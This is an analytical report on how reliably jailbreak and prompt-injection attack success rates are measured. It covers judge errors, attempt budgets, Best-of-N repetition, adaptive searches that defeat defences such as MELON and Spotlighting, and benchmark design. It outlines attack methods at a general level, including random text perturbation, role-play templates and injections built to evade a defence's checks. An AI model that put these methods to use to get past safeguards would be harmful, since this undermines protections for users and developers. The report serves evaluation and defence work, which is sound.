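Each source of evidence favours a particular kind of attacker. A contest gives people a deadline and a set of tasks, so it rewards methods that are quick to write. A criminal might spend three weeks on one prompt or hide their activity from Minerva's developers, but the Italian students had no reason to do either. The participants in the American study received a $15 gift card whether or not they succeeded, and could stop at any time.

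Google's reports cover only the misuse it detected. Suppose a company catches 90% of attackers who use crude pretexts and 10% of those who use subtle ones. If 100 of each are active, it will find 90 crude attackers and 10 subtle ones, and could wrongly conclude that subtle attacks are rare. The reports also give examples instead of counts, so nobody can use them to calculate how common each family of prompts is.

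Public collections have a similar gap. Shen and colleagues found jailbreaks by searching for labels such as "jailbreak" and "bypass", mostly in places set up for sharing prompts, so they could collect only what people chose to post and label. Some Discord users asked others not to pass prompts on to public sites, to avoid detection. One cluster of prompts took 109 days to get from Discord to the prompt websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Anyone collecting only from those public sites would have found that cluster months late and missed the prompts that stayed private.

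## How reliable are reported attack success rates?

The same responses can produce very different success rates, depending on how researchers judge them. Nguyen and colleagues translated 50 harmful requests into four languages with little training data, including Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and sent the translations to three small open models. They judged the replies in three ways. A keyword check, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, gave a rate of 96.0%. A classifier trained on human preferences gave 62.7%, and a language model that looked for specific and convincing answers gave 2.7%. Among eight attacks, translation ranked first by the first two methods and last by the third.

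### What counts as a success?

The keyword check failed because most of the replies neither refused nor answered the request. When Nguyen and colleagues read 50 responses from one of the models, Vicuna, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. For example, a model given a Zulu version of the paint question might reply "What colour do red and blue paint make?", which isn't a refusal but doesn't give the answer, "purple".

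Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a benchmark around this problem. They had tried to reproduce a published 43% success rate against GPT-4 for requests in Scots Gaelic, and got replies that were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their judge is a language model with written instructions. It decides whether a reply refuses, then rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing the reply is. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

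score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A reply rated 2 for specific and 3 for convincing scores (0.25 + 0.5) ÷ 2, or 0.375. Nguyen and colleagues used the same instructions for their language-model judge and required more than 0.5 for a success.

To compare judges, Souly and colleagues collected five human ratings for each of 1,361 responses to 17 jailbreaks and treated the median as the truth.

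| Judge | Average overestimate, on a scale from 0 to 1 | Agreement with people on the ranking of jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword check | 0.484 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 with a harm scale | 0.208 | 0.16 |
| PAIR's judge | 0.152 | 0.25 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.013 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT instructions | 0.012 | 0.85 |

The last column is a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order. The keyword check therefore had a worse fault than exaggeration, since it tended to rank the less useful jailbreaks first.

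Souly and colleagues traced this to a side effect of jailbreaks, which often make the model less capable. They applied 37 jailbreaks to requests sent to Dolphin, a model without safety training. Dolphin had no refusals to overcome, so any difference in the quality of its answers came from the jailbreaks. They also applied the jailbreaks to harmless multiple-choice questions for GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks best at preventing refusals tended to damage the answers most. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, trained models to refuse subjects such as mathematics, where a correct answer is easy to check. Every jailbreak they tried got past the ban on mathematics, but accuracy fell by up to 92%.

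Stronger models lose less performance when jailbroken. Zhu and colleagues tested their 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models using harmless biology questions. With nearly all of the jailbreaks, Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort performed almost as well as it did without them, although performance still dropped on tasks that need a lot of reasoning. A jailbreak that produced useless answers from a 2023 model may therefore produce useful ones from a newer model.

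### Attempts, settings and requests

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that success rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and do so accurately. Studies often fail to estimate comparable quantities because they allow one attack more attempts than another. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. Their main example is a 2023 study that reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for GCG. The new method had 392 attempts at each request (eight responses at each of 49 sampling settings), while GCG had one.

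Simply repeating a plain request can look like an effective jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 50 times each, with the sampling temperature set high to make its word choices more random. Their judge accepted at least one response for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier comparison had reached 88% with about as many attempts, though with a different judge. Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test on 50 requests at an ordinary temperature. With one response per request, the attack success rate for Llama 2 was zero by all three judging methods. With 100 responses per request, it was 100% by the keyword check, 50% by the language-model judge and about 42% by an informal reading by hand.

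The number of attempts allowed can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. Against Vicuna, a method that keeps rewording the request succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 responses per request. DeepInception, which wraps the request in nested science fiction, succeeded on 32% with one response per request. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed both methods at most five responses, rewording fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%. They had also cut the rewording method from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change.

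Attack success rates usually count an attack as successful if any one of many attempts works. That suits an attacker who needs only one answer, but it overstates success for an attacker who needs a reliable prompt. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) found that success rates fell by up to 30 percentage points when a prompt had to work more than once.

Reported success rates also depend on an attack's settings. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) tested PAIR and a cipher attack with a range of settings and found that other settings succeeded on requests that the best single setting missed. The best setting's rate can therefore overstate how often a typical attempt succeeds and understate how many requests would succeed for an attacker who tries every setting.

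Reported rates also depend on which requests are tested. Of the 520 requests in AdvBench, 24 ask for bomb-making instructions, as Souly and colleagues point out, so a jailbreak that works on that subject counts as a success 24 times. Some requests labelled harmful are also harmless. The 160 that Chouldechova and colleagues took from the earlier comparison include one about how adult content creators manage their online presence, and only one of the ten on political activity clearly broke OpenAI's policy. This also weakens their own 83% figure, since an ordinary answer to a harmless question counts towards it.

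### The MLCommons benchmark

Version 1.0 of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, from October 2026, meets the first condition better than most studies. Maple and colleagues gave every model the same seed requests, the same attacks and one attempt at each prompt. To choose the seeds, they ran about 12,000 public test prompts on 12 models and kept those that drew an apparently unsafe answer from at least two of them. They then favoured the prompts that most models had handled safely, and two people picked 264 in total, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm.

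Of the eight open-weight models, three were small (Gemma 3N E4B, LFM2-24B-A2B and Qwen 2.5 7B) and five were larger (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7). Each model received every seed in plain form and in disguise. Maple and colleagues left one of the twelve attacks out of the analysis because their judge couldn't handle it properly, so the results cover eleven.

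Their main measure is the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = share of safe responses to plain requests − share of safe responses under attack

Overall, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The gap in version 0.5 was 19.8 points, but that version used different models, seeds, attacks and judges, so the smaller gap doesn't show that models have become safer.

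The average also combines two different groups. The three small models had a mean gap of about 21 points, which implies that the five larger ones averaged roughly zero, since (8 × 7.57 − 3 × 21) ÷ 5 is about −0.5. GPT-OSS 120B had a gap of 3.3 points. Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 had negative gaps, so they gave fewer unsafe responses to jailbreaks than to plain requests. The figure for one small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, may be too high, because Maple and colleagues used that model to choose the attack settings and to help write the prompts for one attack.

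They offer several explanations for the negative gaps but can't yet choose between them. A model may fail to understand the disguised request, or it may recognise the style of a jailbreak and refuse whatever the prompt contains. The judge may also fail to decode an unsafe answer. Putting the paint question in the same disguises could separate the first two explanations. A model that refuses to name the colour is reacting to the disguise, while one that gives an irrelevant reply probably can't read it.

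Role-play and template attacks had the highest rate of unsafe responses, at 35.7%, followed by wrappers and schemas, such as a request placed in a field of a data file, at 32.8%. Encoding, direct override and the two kinds of perturbation had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%, only slightly above the 11.08% for plain requests. The excluded attack was the only one in the framing and deception category, so the benchmark has no result for that category, where some distraction prompts might belong.

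The results by type of harm are harder to interpret. Unsafe responses about violent crime rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, and those about indiscriminate weapons from 3.65% to 17.85%, while those involving sexual content fell from 20.31% to 17.67%. With 24 seeds and eight models, the 1.56% is three responses out of 192. Maple and colleagues suggest that the attacks had the most effect where models normally refuse most, because there were more refusals to get past. That is plausible, but under attack the rates for all 11 types of harm were between 14.78% and 22.66%, and a judge that wrongly flagged a steady share of odd-looking responses would also bring the rates closer together.

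### A correction that gives an impossible answer

Maple and colleagues checked their judge, a group of language models working in stages, against 859 human-labelled responses. Nine people labelled the first 40 and agreed well on which were unsafe, and one person labelled the rest. The judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. The researchers had tuned it to miss as few unsafe responses as possible, which tends to increase false alarms.

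There is a standard way to correct for such errors, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend for language-model judges. Let θ be the true share of unsafe responses, p the share that the judge flags, m its miss rate and f its false-alarm rate. The flagged responses consist of the unsafe ones that the judge catches and the safe ones that it flags by mistake:

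p = (1 − m) × θ + f × (1 − θ)

Solving for the true share gives

θ = (p − f) ÷ (1 − m − f)

With the MLCommons error rates, the divisor is 1 − 0.164 − 0.379, or 0.457. If every response in the benchmark had been safe, the judge should still have flagged 37.9% of them. Any unsafe responses should have pushed the total higher, since the judge catches 83.6% of those. Yet it flagged only 18.65% of the responses to jailbreaks, and the correction gives

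θ = (0.1865 − 0.379) ÷ 0.457 = −0.42

A success rate cannot be negative, so the estimate of −42% is impossible. The estimate for plain requests is −59%, and even the one for role-play attacks is −5%. Lee and colleagues cut off their estimated ranges at zero, but doing the same here would set every estimated true rate to zero and eliminate the Resilience Gap.

The 37.9% false-alarm rate can't have applied to the benchmark as a whole. The share of responses a judge flags always lies between its rate for safe responses and its rate for unsafe ones. If the judge flags unsafe responses more often than safe ones, its false-alarm rate was therefore at most 18.65% under attack and 11.08% on plain requests. Chance is unlikely to explain so large a difference. Even if only 200 of the 859 labelled responses were safe, the standard error of the 37.9% would be about 3.4 points, or somewhat more because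 the responses came from 15 seeds.

A more likely explanation is that the labelled set contained harder cases. Suppose the judge flags 2% of plain refusals and 60% of harmless but confusing replies, such as a rambling story. If 62% of the safe responses in the labelled set are confusing, the judge's false-alarm rate on that set is about 38%. If only 20% are confusing in the full benchmark, the same judge's rate falls to 13.6%.

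Error rates measured on a calibration set (the human-labelled sample) apply to another set of responses only if the judge's errors depend on nothing except whether a response is really unsafe. The correction by Lee and colleagues relies on this assumption whenever the two sets differ. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that small departures from it can matter a lot, because the correction divides by 1 − m − f (Youden's J). With J at 0.457 and few unsafe responses, a one-point error in the false-alarm rate shifts the corrected rate by about 2.2 points. When Fiedler had models answer biology exam questions, one judge had a J of 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for another's. Using one calibration set for both models in that subject could produce a confident estimate that the worse model was better.

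Comparing uncorrected rates can also mislead, because a judge's false alarms don't cancel when one rate is divided by another. Maple and colleagues grade each model by dividing its unsafe rate by that of a reference model, and they expect this to remove part of the shared error. Suppose the judge misses 16.4% of unsafe responses and flags 10% of safe ones for both models, and the true unsafe rates are 2% for the reference model and 10% for the other. The judge then flags 11.5% and 17.4% of responses. The second model's true rate is five times the reference model's, which would earn it the lowest grade, "Poor", but its measured rate is only 1.5 times as high, so it gets "Fair".

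### Why a judge's errors depend on the attack

Each family of attack produces a different kind of reply for the judge to interpret. After a role-play prompt, the judge has to decide whether a character's speech contains real instructions. It may have to decode the reply to an encoding attack before assessing it. Gibberish suffixes may produce more confused replies, which Chouldechova and colleagues suggest could trigger false alarms. For DeepInception, whose answers are stories, Nguyen and colleagues' classifier counted none of the 150 results as a success, while their language-model judge counted 37.3%.

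Differences like these can create a ranking where none exists. Suppose two families each succeed 10% of the time, and the judge catches 84% of the successes in both. If it wrongly flags 5% of the failures in one family and 30% in the other, the reported rates are:

- first family: 0.10 × 84% + 0.90 × 5% = 12.9%
- second family: 0.10 × 84% + 0.90 × 30% = 35.4%

That is roughly the gap between encoding and role-play attacks in the MLCommons results. Role-play may well be the stronger attack, as earlier studies also found, but Maple and colleagues haven't published separate error rates for each category, so readers can't tell how much of the gap comes from the judge. Two of the twelve attacks weren't in the labelled set.

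Judge errors can also distort comparisons between models, even when the judge is equally accurate on both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each give unsafe responses half the time, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the responses from each. But it wrongly flags more safe responses from one model and misses more unsafe responses from the other, so the reported attack success rates are 60% and 46%.

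*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) presents the largest human check of these errors. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models and collected 6,642 responses that a StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful. People rated only 1,437 of them (22%) as harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) On a balanced subset of these responses, four other judges did little better than chance on average. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy on replies to plain requests ranged from 45% for Llama-3.1-8B to 58% for Gemma-27B.

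These figures exaggerate how bad the judges are in general. One judge had already flagged every response in the sample as a successful attack, so the sample left out most of the obvious refusals that judges get right. But a study that reports successes relies on the responses a judge has flagged, and in this sample most of those flags were wrong.

### How a search finds the judge's mistakes

A search program keeps whatever the judge rewards, and it can't distinguish a real success from a false alarm. Suppose that on a difficult request each attempt has a 0.1% chance of a real success and a 1% chance of a false alarm. If the search stops at the first response the judge accepts, the chance that this response is a false alarm is 1 ÷ 1.1, or about 91%.

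This calculation assumes that the program tries prompts blindly. Revising prompts according to the judge's scores can lead to more scoring errors, because it favors prompts that produce the kind of reply the judge tends to score wrongly. The distraction search did something like this when GPT-3.5 was its judge.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tests both kinds of search. Best-of-N makes small random changes to a prompt, up to 10,000 times in these tests, and keeps the response that the judge rates most harmful. In one comparison of five attacks, it had the highest success rate before the researchers adjusted for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. The adjustment multiplies the success rate by the share of flagged responses that people confirmed as harmful. It is rough, because a request with several flagged responses has several chances to include one that is actually harmful. A version of GCG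 guided by a judge's score was also hard to assess. On its outputs from Llama-3.1-8B, a separate judge called JailJudge did slightly worse than chance at telling harmful responses from harmless ones. Human ratings of harm stayed largely flat as the attacks progressed.

Using one judge to guide the search and another to report the result helps only if the two make different mistakes. In the same study, nearly all the judges sometimes agreed on the wrong verdict, and when three of them misjudged a response, the fourth usually did too. Collecting several flagged responses for each request, instead of stopping at the first, makes it more likely that at least one is a real success, but someone still has to read them to know which.

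## How far do fixed template sets understate the threat?

*The Attacker Moves Second*, published by Nasr and colleagues in October 2025, tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. One of the twelve was Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. Its developers had reported that a standard set of attacks succeeded 2% of the time. Nasr and colleagues succeeded 96% of the time, using a program that revised its prompts after seeing how earlier ones had failed.

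### Twelve defences under stronger attack

Three of the defences add instructions to the model's prompt, three train the model on examples of attacks, four use a separate filter, and two rely on a test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attacks they expected to work best from four kinds: gradient-guided search, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and attacks by humans. All four kinds follow the four-step loop described earlier. The reinforcement-learning attacker also read the methods section of the paper that proposed the defence. On HarmBench, it succeeded 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks, and 98% of the time against RPO, which adds a protective prompt.

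The prompt-injection results allow a closer comparison because the researchers ran a fixed attack and an evolutionary search on the same benchmark, AgentDojo. In it, an AI assistant carries out simulated office tasks while exposed to injected text meant to divert it. The fixed attack was a single template that comes with the benchmark. The search could make up to 800 queries in each of 80 cases.

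| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

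The fixed template understated the risk even without an added defence. It failed in 70% of cases against plain Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the search succeeded every time. A low attack success rate against a defended model may therefore reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence.

On Gemini, though, the fixed template ranked the defences in roughly the right order. The two defences that held it to 0% also held up best against the search, and Spotlighting, which marks off text with special symbols, made almost no difference against either attack. The 1% success rate that Nasr and colleagues quote for fixed attacks on Spotlighting matches their run on Meta-SecAlign, a model that already resisted the template. On GPT-5 Mini, the template scored 0% against everything, so it couldn't rank the defences.

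PIGuard, a filter, is the main exception to the 90% figure, but with it in place Gemini completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without it. GPT-5 Mini also resisted better than the other models. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would overcome it. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. Their twelve defences also exclude designs in which the assistant fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text, because their attack would have failed in most of the chosen cases.

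The gap was smaller in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), which compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive attack against each defence. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B the gap was 11.5 points. Some of the difference from the October 2025 results comes from choosing the best of several fixed attacks, which raises the fixed score. Even so, the fixed attacks' success rate on Qwen3-4B was only about half that of the adaptive attacks.

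### People against the search program

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote injections, watched the assistant respond and tried again. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the search program had also attacked, while the program succeeded in 69% of them.

Many people attempted each scenario and the program had one run, so this doesn't mean that a typical person beats the program. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the program did better than the other two. Most submissions also failed. Fewer than 1% succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting, but a defender who faces hundreds of people has to stop all of them.

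### Known prompts stop working

Part of the gap comes from the age of the prompts in a fixed set, since developers patch the jailbreaks that circulate widely.

*JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu et al., 2025) ran the same black-box jailbreaks against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks for seven months, starting in January 2024. After OpenAI moved GPT-3.5 to a new version in February, every attack except PAIR became less successful on it, and most of the handwritten and encoded prompts largely stopped working. GPTFuzzer, PAIR and TAP, which revise their prompts, stayed fairly stable. GPT-4 kept the same version throughout, and its only declines were minor ones, in one handwritten template and in Base64. The prompts were equally old for both models, so the update probably caused the drop on GPT-3.5. The test doesn't show whether OpenAI had trained on those particular prompts or had improved safety training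 in general.

Llama 3 provides clearer evidence that a model can learn to reject a template. When Chu and colleagues sent it 160 requests in plain words, it answered 39% of them, though Chouldechova and colleagues pointed out that many of the requests were mild. When the same requests were put into AIM, an old role-play template, Llama 3 answered none. It would have scored perfectly on a test that used only AIM, even though an attacker would have done better without the template.

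Filters can also make fixed templates understate the threat. Prompt Guard cut AIM's average success rate across the study's models from 62% to 0%, but PAIR's only from 64% to 56% and TAP's from 65% to 59%. A developer who tested this filter only on well-known templates would greatly overestimate how well it blocks attacks like PAIR and TAP.

Old templates still work on some models. AIM succeeded on every request against DeepSeek-V3, the newest model in the study, so a template's age is a poor predictor of how well it works unless the target model's developer has acted against that template.

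### Prompts chosen for one model

A prompt can also be weak because someone selected it for its success on a different model, even if nobody has patched anything. Chu and colleagues tested this effect by running several attacks directly on Llama 3 and, separately, reusing prompts that the same attacks had produced for Vicuna, an older open model.

| Attack | New search on Llama 3 | Vicuna prompts reused on Llama 3 |
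|---|---|---|
| LAA | 88% | 36% |
| AutoDAN | 52% | 30% |
| GCG | 51% | 27% |
| TAP | 47% | 35% |
| PAIR | 46% | 27% |

LAA starts from a handwritten template and improves it by random search. Each row uses one method throughout, so the comparison shows what an attacker gains by running a new search on the actual target. All the reused sets scored below the 39% for plain requests, and all the new searches scored above it. A tester using the Vicuna prompts would conclude that none of the five methods helps against Llama 3.

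### A fixed list can't respond to a defence

A search can also exploit how a particular defence works. MELON runs the assistant twice, once on the user's task and once on a harmless instruction to summarise the material. If both runs take the same action, such as sending an email, MELON flags the material as containing an injected command.

Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the fixed template succeeded 23% of the time. The search program, which tested its injections against the live system, reached 76% without any description of the defence, because some of its injections happened to work only in the first run. When Nasr and colleagues gave the program full details of MELON, it soon wrote injections that took effect only if the assistant was doing the user's real task, and its success rate rose to 95%.

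The program tried encodings, other languages, data formats and fake system messages, and the researchers noticed no completely new strategy. A fixed set could contain all of these techniques and still lack the version that works against the target. This agrees with the experiments on automated discovery, where recombining and tuning known attacks produced most of the gains.

### Trying again

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) showed how much an attacker can gain from repetition alone. The program randomly switches capital letters, scrambles characters and adds typing errors to each request. It keeps trying new variations, without using earlier failures to guide them, until an answer looks harmful or the budget runs out.

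With up to 10,000 versions of each of 159 requests, the method succeeded on 89% of the requests against GPT-4o and 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both 2024 models. A single plain request succeeded 0.6% of the time against the Claude model. With only 100 versions of each request, the method still succeeded on 41% of requests against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about 50% against GPT-4o, where the whole run cost $9. The researchers read every answer that their judge had flagged, so these rates are less likely than most to be inflated by false positives.

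Both the random changes and the repetition matter. With 500 attempts per request, altered versions succeeded on 56% of requests against GPT-4o, 22 times the rate for sending the unaltered request 500 times.

Hughes and colleagues then sent each successful prompt to the same model another 100 times. At the original settings, text prompts produced a harmful answer about 30% of the time on average, with a range of 15% to 46% across models. A tester who saves successful prompts as a static set and replays each one once will therefore record a success rate of about 30%, even though every prompt has already worked on that model.

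Combining techniques can reduce the number of attempts an attack needs. The researchers put 100 examples of a model complying with harmful requests in front of each new request. This prefix alone succeeded on 6.3% of requests against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reaching 74% took about 6,000 randomly changed versions of each request without the prefix, and 274 with it. Testing each technique separately would therefore make the prefix look nearly harmless. The combined prompt that Wei and colleagues used on Claude v1.3 had a similar effect.

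### What does a 2% success rate mean?

Suppose a static test sends each request once and reports a success rate of 2%. If every request has the same 2% chance on every attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.98^100 = 0.87

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts per request would succeed on 87% of requests. But a 2% success rate could also mean that 2% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, in which case repeated attempts don't help. A test with one attempt per request can't distinguish the two cases.

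Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined each request in the Best-of-N data separately. Each request's success rate followed the formula for independent attempts, so repetition helps. But the chance of success on each attempt varied enormously between requests, and for many it was tiny. The overall success rate therefore rises quickly at first, as the easy requests succeed, and then more slowly.

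Suppose 10% of requests have a 14% chance of success per attempt, 30% have a 2% chance, and 60% have a 0.01% chance. The average is again about 2%.

| Requests | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All have a 2% chance | 2% | 87% | nearly 100% |
| 2% always succeed, the rest never do | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| The mixture | 2% | 37% | 78% |

The mixture comes close to the Claude 3.5 Sonnet results of 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000. The data therefore support something between the two simple cases, much nearer to the first if the attacker can make thousands of attempts. The 87% figure is still too high a forecast for 100 attempts.

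The spread of success chances also affects which attack looks most dangerous. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared random text changes with another attack method, ADV-LLM, on GPT-4.1-mini. ADV-LLM did better with one attempt per request, but random changes had overtaken it by the 15th attempt.

They also proposed a way to forecast the success rate after N attempts from a smaller test of n attempts:

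rate after N = 1 − (1 − rate after n) × (n ÷ N)^α

The exponent α depends on how the chance of success varies between requests, and it is smaller when more requests are very hard. If α is 0.4 and 60% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.4, or 84%. In their tests, forecasts from 100 attempts missed the true rate at 1,000 by less than two percentage points on average, compared with about 12 for a simpler method.

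Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that the exponent α stays constant. In tests on small open models, mostly with random noise added to the model's internal representation of the prompt, α rose as the number of attempts grew. If that holds elsewhere, forecasts with a fixed exponent will understate what a very persistent attacker can do. Hughes and colleagues had already found that their forecasts were too low for the models on which the attack eventually did best.

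Some requests may still fail no matter how many times they are tried. Under stricter judging, up to 43 of the 400 requests that Biroli tested never succeeded in 10,000 attempts. Their chance of success is probably below about 0.03% per attempt, and may be zero.

### The case for static sets

Static sets are useful because they take few resources to run, and anyone can repeat the same prompts next month or on another model. A fixed list with one attempt per prompt also avoids unequal budgets of queries, computing or time, which make attacks hard to compare, according to *AdversariaLLM* (2025). In the seven-month test by Chu and colleagues, reusing the same handwritten templates made the effect of the February update easy to see.

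According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a fixed set that the developer hasn't trained on measures whether a defence generalises to other attacks of a declared kind, while a new attack on the defended system measures whether the defence has changed where the weaknesses are. The survey describes both tests as necessary.

A static set does not always understate the risk, because a judge that labels harmless answers as harmful can inflate its score. In Biroli's audit of answers from Qwen2.5-3B, human reviewers agreed with only 14% of the harmful verdicts from one automatic judge, Granite Guardian, and with 79% of those from the HarmBench classifier. But they also found harm in about 3% of the answers that both judges had passed, with a margin of 1% to 9%. Granite Guardian had flagged only 4.4% of all answers, so the harmful answers it missed could outnumber its false alarms. Testers therefore need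 to check in each test whether the judge's errors raise or lower the score.

Another objection is that few attackers resemble the ones in these studies. Nasr and colleagues assume ample computing power and gave their search program each filter's confidence score, which an outsider might never see. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) argues that evaluations should separate possible attacks from feasible ones and account for the attacker's resources. The hackers in Google's reports mostly used simple pretexts, and a set of public templates is a fair test of defenses against someone who pastes a prompt from a forum. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

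The search needed fewer resources than the objection suggests, however. When it succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it typically took between 13 and 46 queries, depending on the defence. It relied on a strong model to write the prompts, but any paying customer could use that model.

Nasr and colleagues also have a reply in principle: they were testing whether a defence can fail at all, not how much effort that takes. Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power, so that a good result reflects the defence and not the attacker's limits. If a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors is enough to defeat a defence, they argue, its developers shouldn't rely on attackers lacking the resources. On this view, testing can never prove that a defence is secure, only that it withstood the strongest attacks the testers could devise.

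That reply is convincing when a developer claims that a defence stops determined attackers, because a static score near zero is weak evidence about such attackers. It is less helpful to an operator who is choosing between imperfect defences and wants to know how much harder each one makes an attack. Adding MELON to GPT-5 Mini lowered the search program's success rate only from 75% to 71%, but the median number of queries in successful attacks rose from 58 to 110. The fixed template scored 0% with and without MELON, so testing with it would have missed both changes.

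## How should a test represent attackers who adapt?

The same list of prompts could represent someone who pastes a jailbreak from a forum once or someone in the first hour of a week-long campaign. To tell these apart, testers also have to specify what the attacker can see, how many attempts they get and what they want.

### Access, budget and aim

In the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues state clearly that they assume an attacker who sends a single prompt, can't see the model's internals and can't respond to a refusal. The results apply only to attackers with those limits.

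When OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 in mid-2026, it gave outside testers information that real attackers don't have. According to the model's system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a new model), the testers could read the reasoning of the program that monitors conversations and see how the filters had classified each attempt. This access makes weaknesses quicker to find, so the results are closer to a worst case than to what a real attacker would achieve in the same time.

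The attacker's aim determines what counts as success. OpenAI worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on many requests without a redesign. It argues that serious hacking takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and that an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each one would get worse results at a much higher cost. It therefore counts how many tasks the jailbroken model solves in CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity problems.

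Automated searches for universal jailbreaks used more than 700,000 GPU hours. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the best jailbreak they found and 83.6% without a jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, the same jailbreak succeeded on 10% of tasks, and on none after further fixes. That last result covers only one attack, which OpenAI had already studied. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models and their safeguards, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round of its own testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block those too, and AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

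### Marking what a test leaves out

A table that lists attack families against the sources that generate them shows which attacks a test covers. Here is one for a small imaginary test. The developer may see examples of the attacks marked "known" beforehand, but not of those marked "hidden".

| Family | People | Rewriting rule | Attacker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | known | known | hidden |
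| Encoding | known | known | hidden |
| Persuasion | known | empty | hidden |
| Distraction | hidden | hidden | hidden |

The developer has seen no distraction prompts from any source and no prompts of any kind from the attacker model. Hiding a family is like holding it out of a detector's training data, and hiding a source does the same for all prompts written by a particular person or system. Both can fail if the developer has seen near-duplicates of the hidden prompts under other names.

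The empty cell is a gap in the test. Someone could write a rule that inserts any request into a stock plea for help, but these testers haven't. Marking the cell as untested stops readers from assuming that the defence passed. Other combinations hardly exist, such as optimised gibberish written by hand, and a table should distinguish those from gaps.

### A small design with numbers

Suppose the testers have 264 requests, as many as MLCommons used. They assign 24 at random to each of the 11 filled cells and allow up to 100 prompts per request, with revisions after each reply. These invented results show the number of requests on which the attack has succeeded so far:

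| Attacks | Requests | After 1 prompt | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known family, known source | 120 | 0 | 0 | 2 (2%) |
| Known family, hidden source | 72 | 1 (1%) | 9 (13%) | 36 (50%) |
| Hidden family | 72 | 4 (6%) | 12 (17%) | 27 (38%) |

A developer who sent each known attack once would see no successes. Over the whole test, the success rate rises from 2% after one prompt to 25% after 100. Even 25% is too low for an attacker who can tell which methods work, because they would stop using the known prompts and rely on the attacker model, which succeeds half the time.

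Now suppose that the testers send one prompt per request and none of the 264 succeeds. If the true success rate is p and the requests are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^264. Setting it to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/264) = 1.1%

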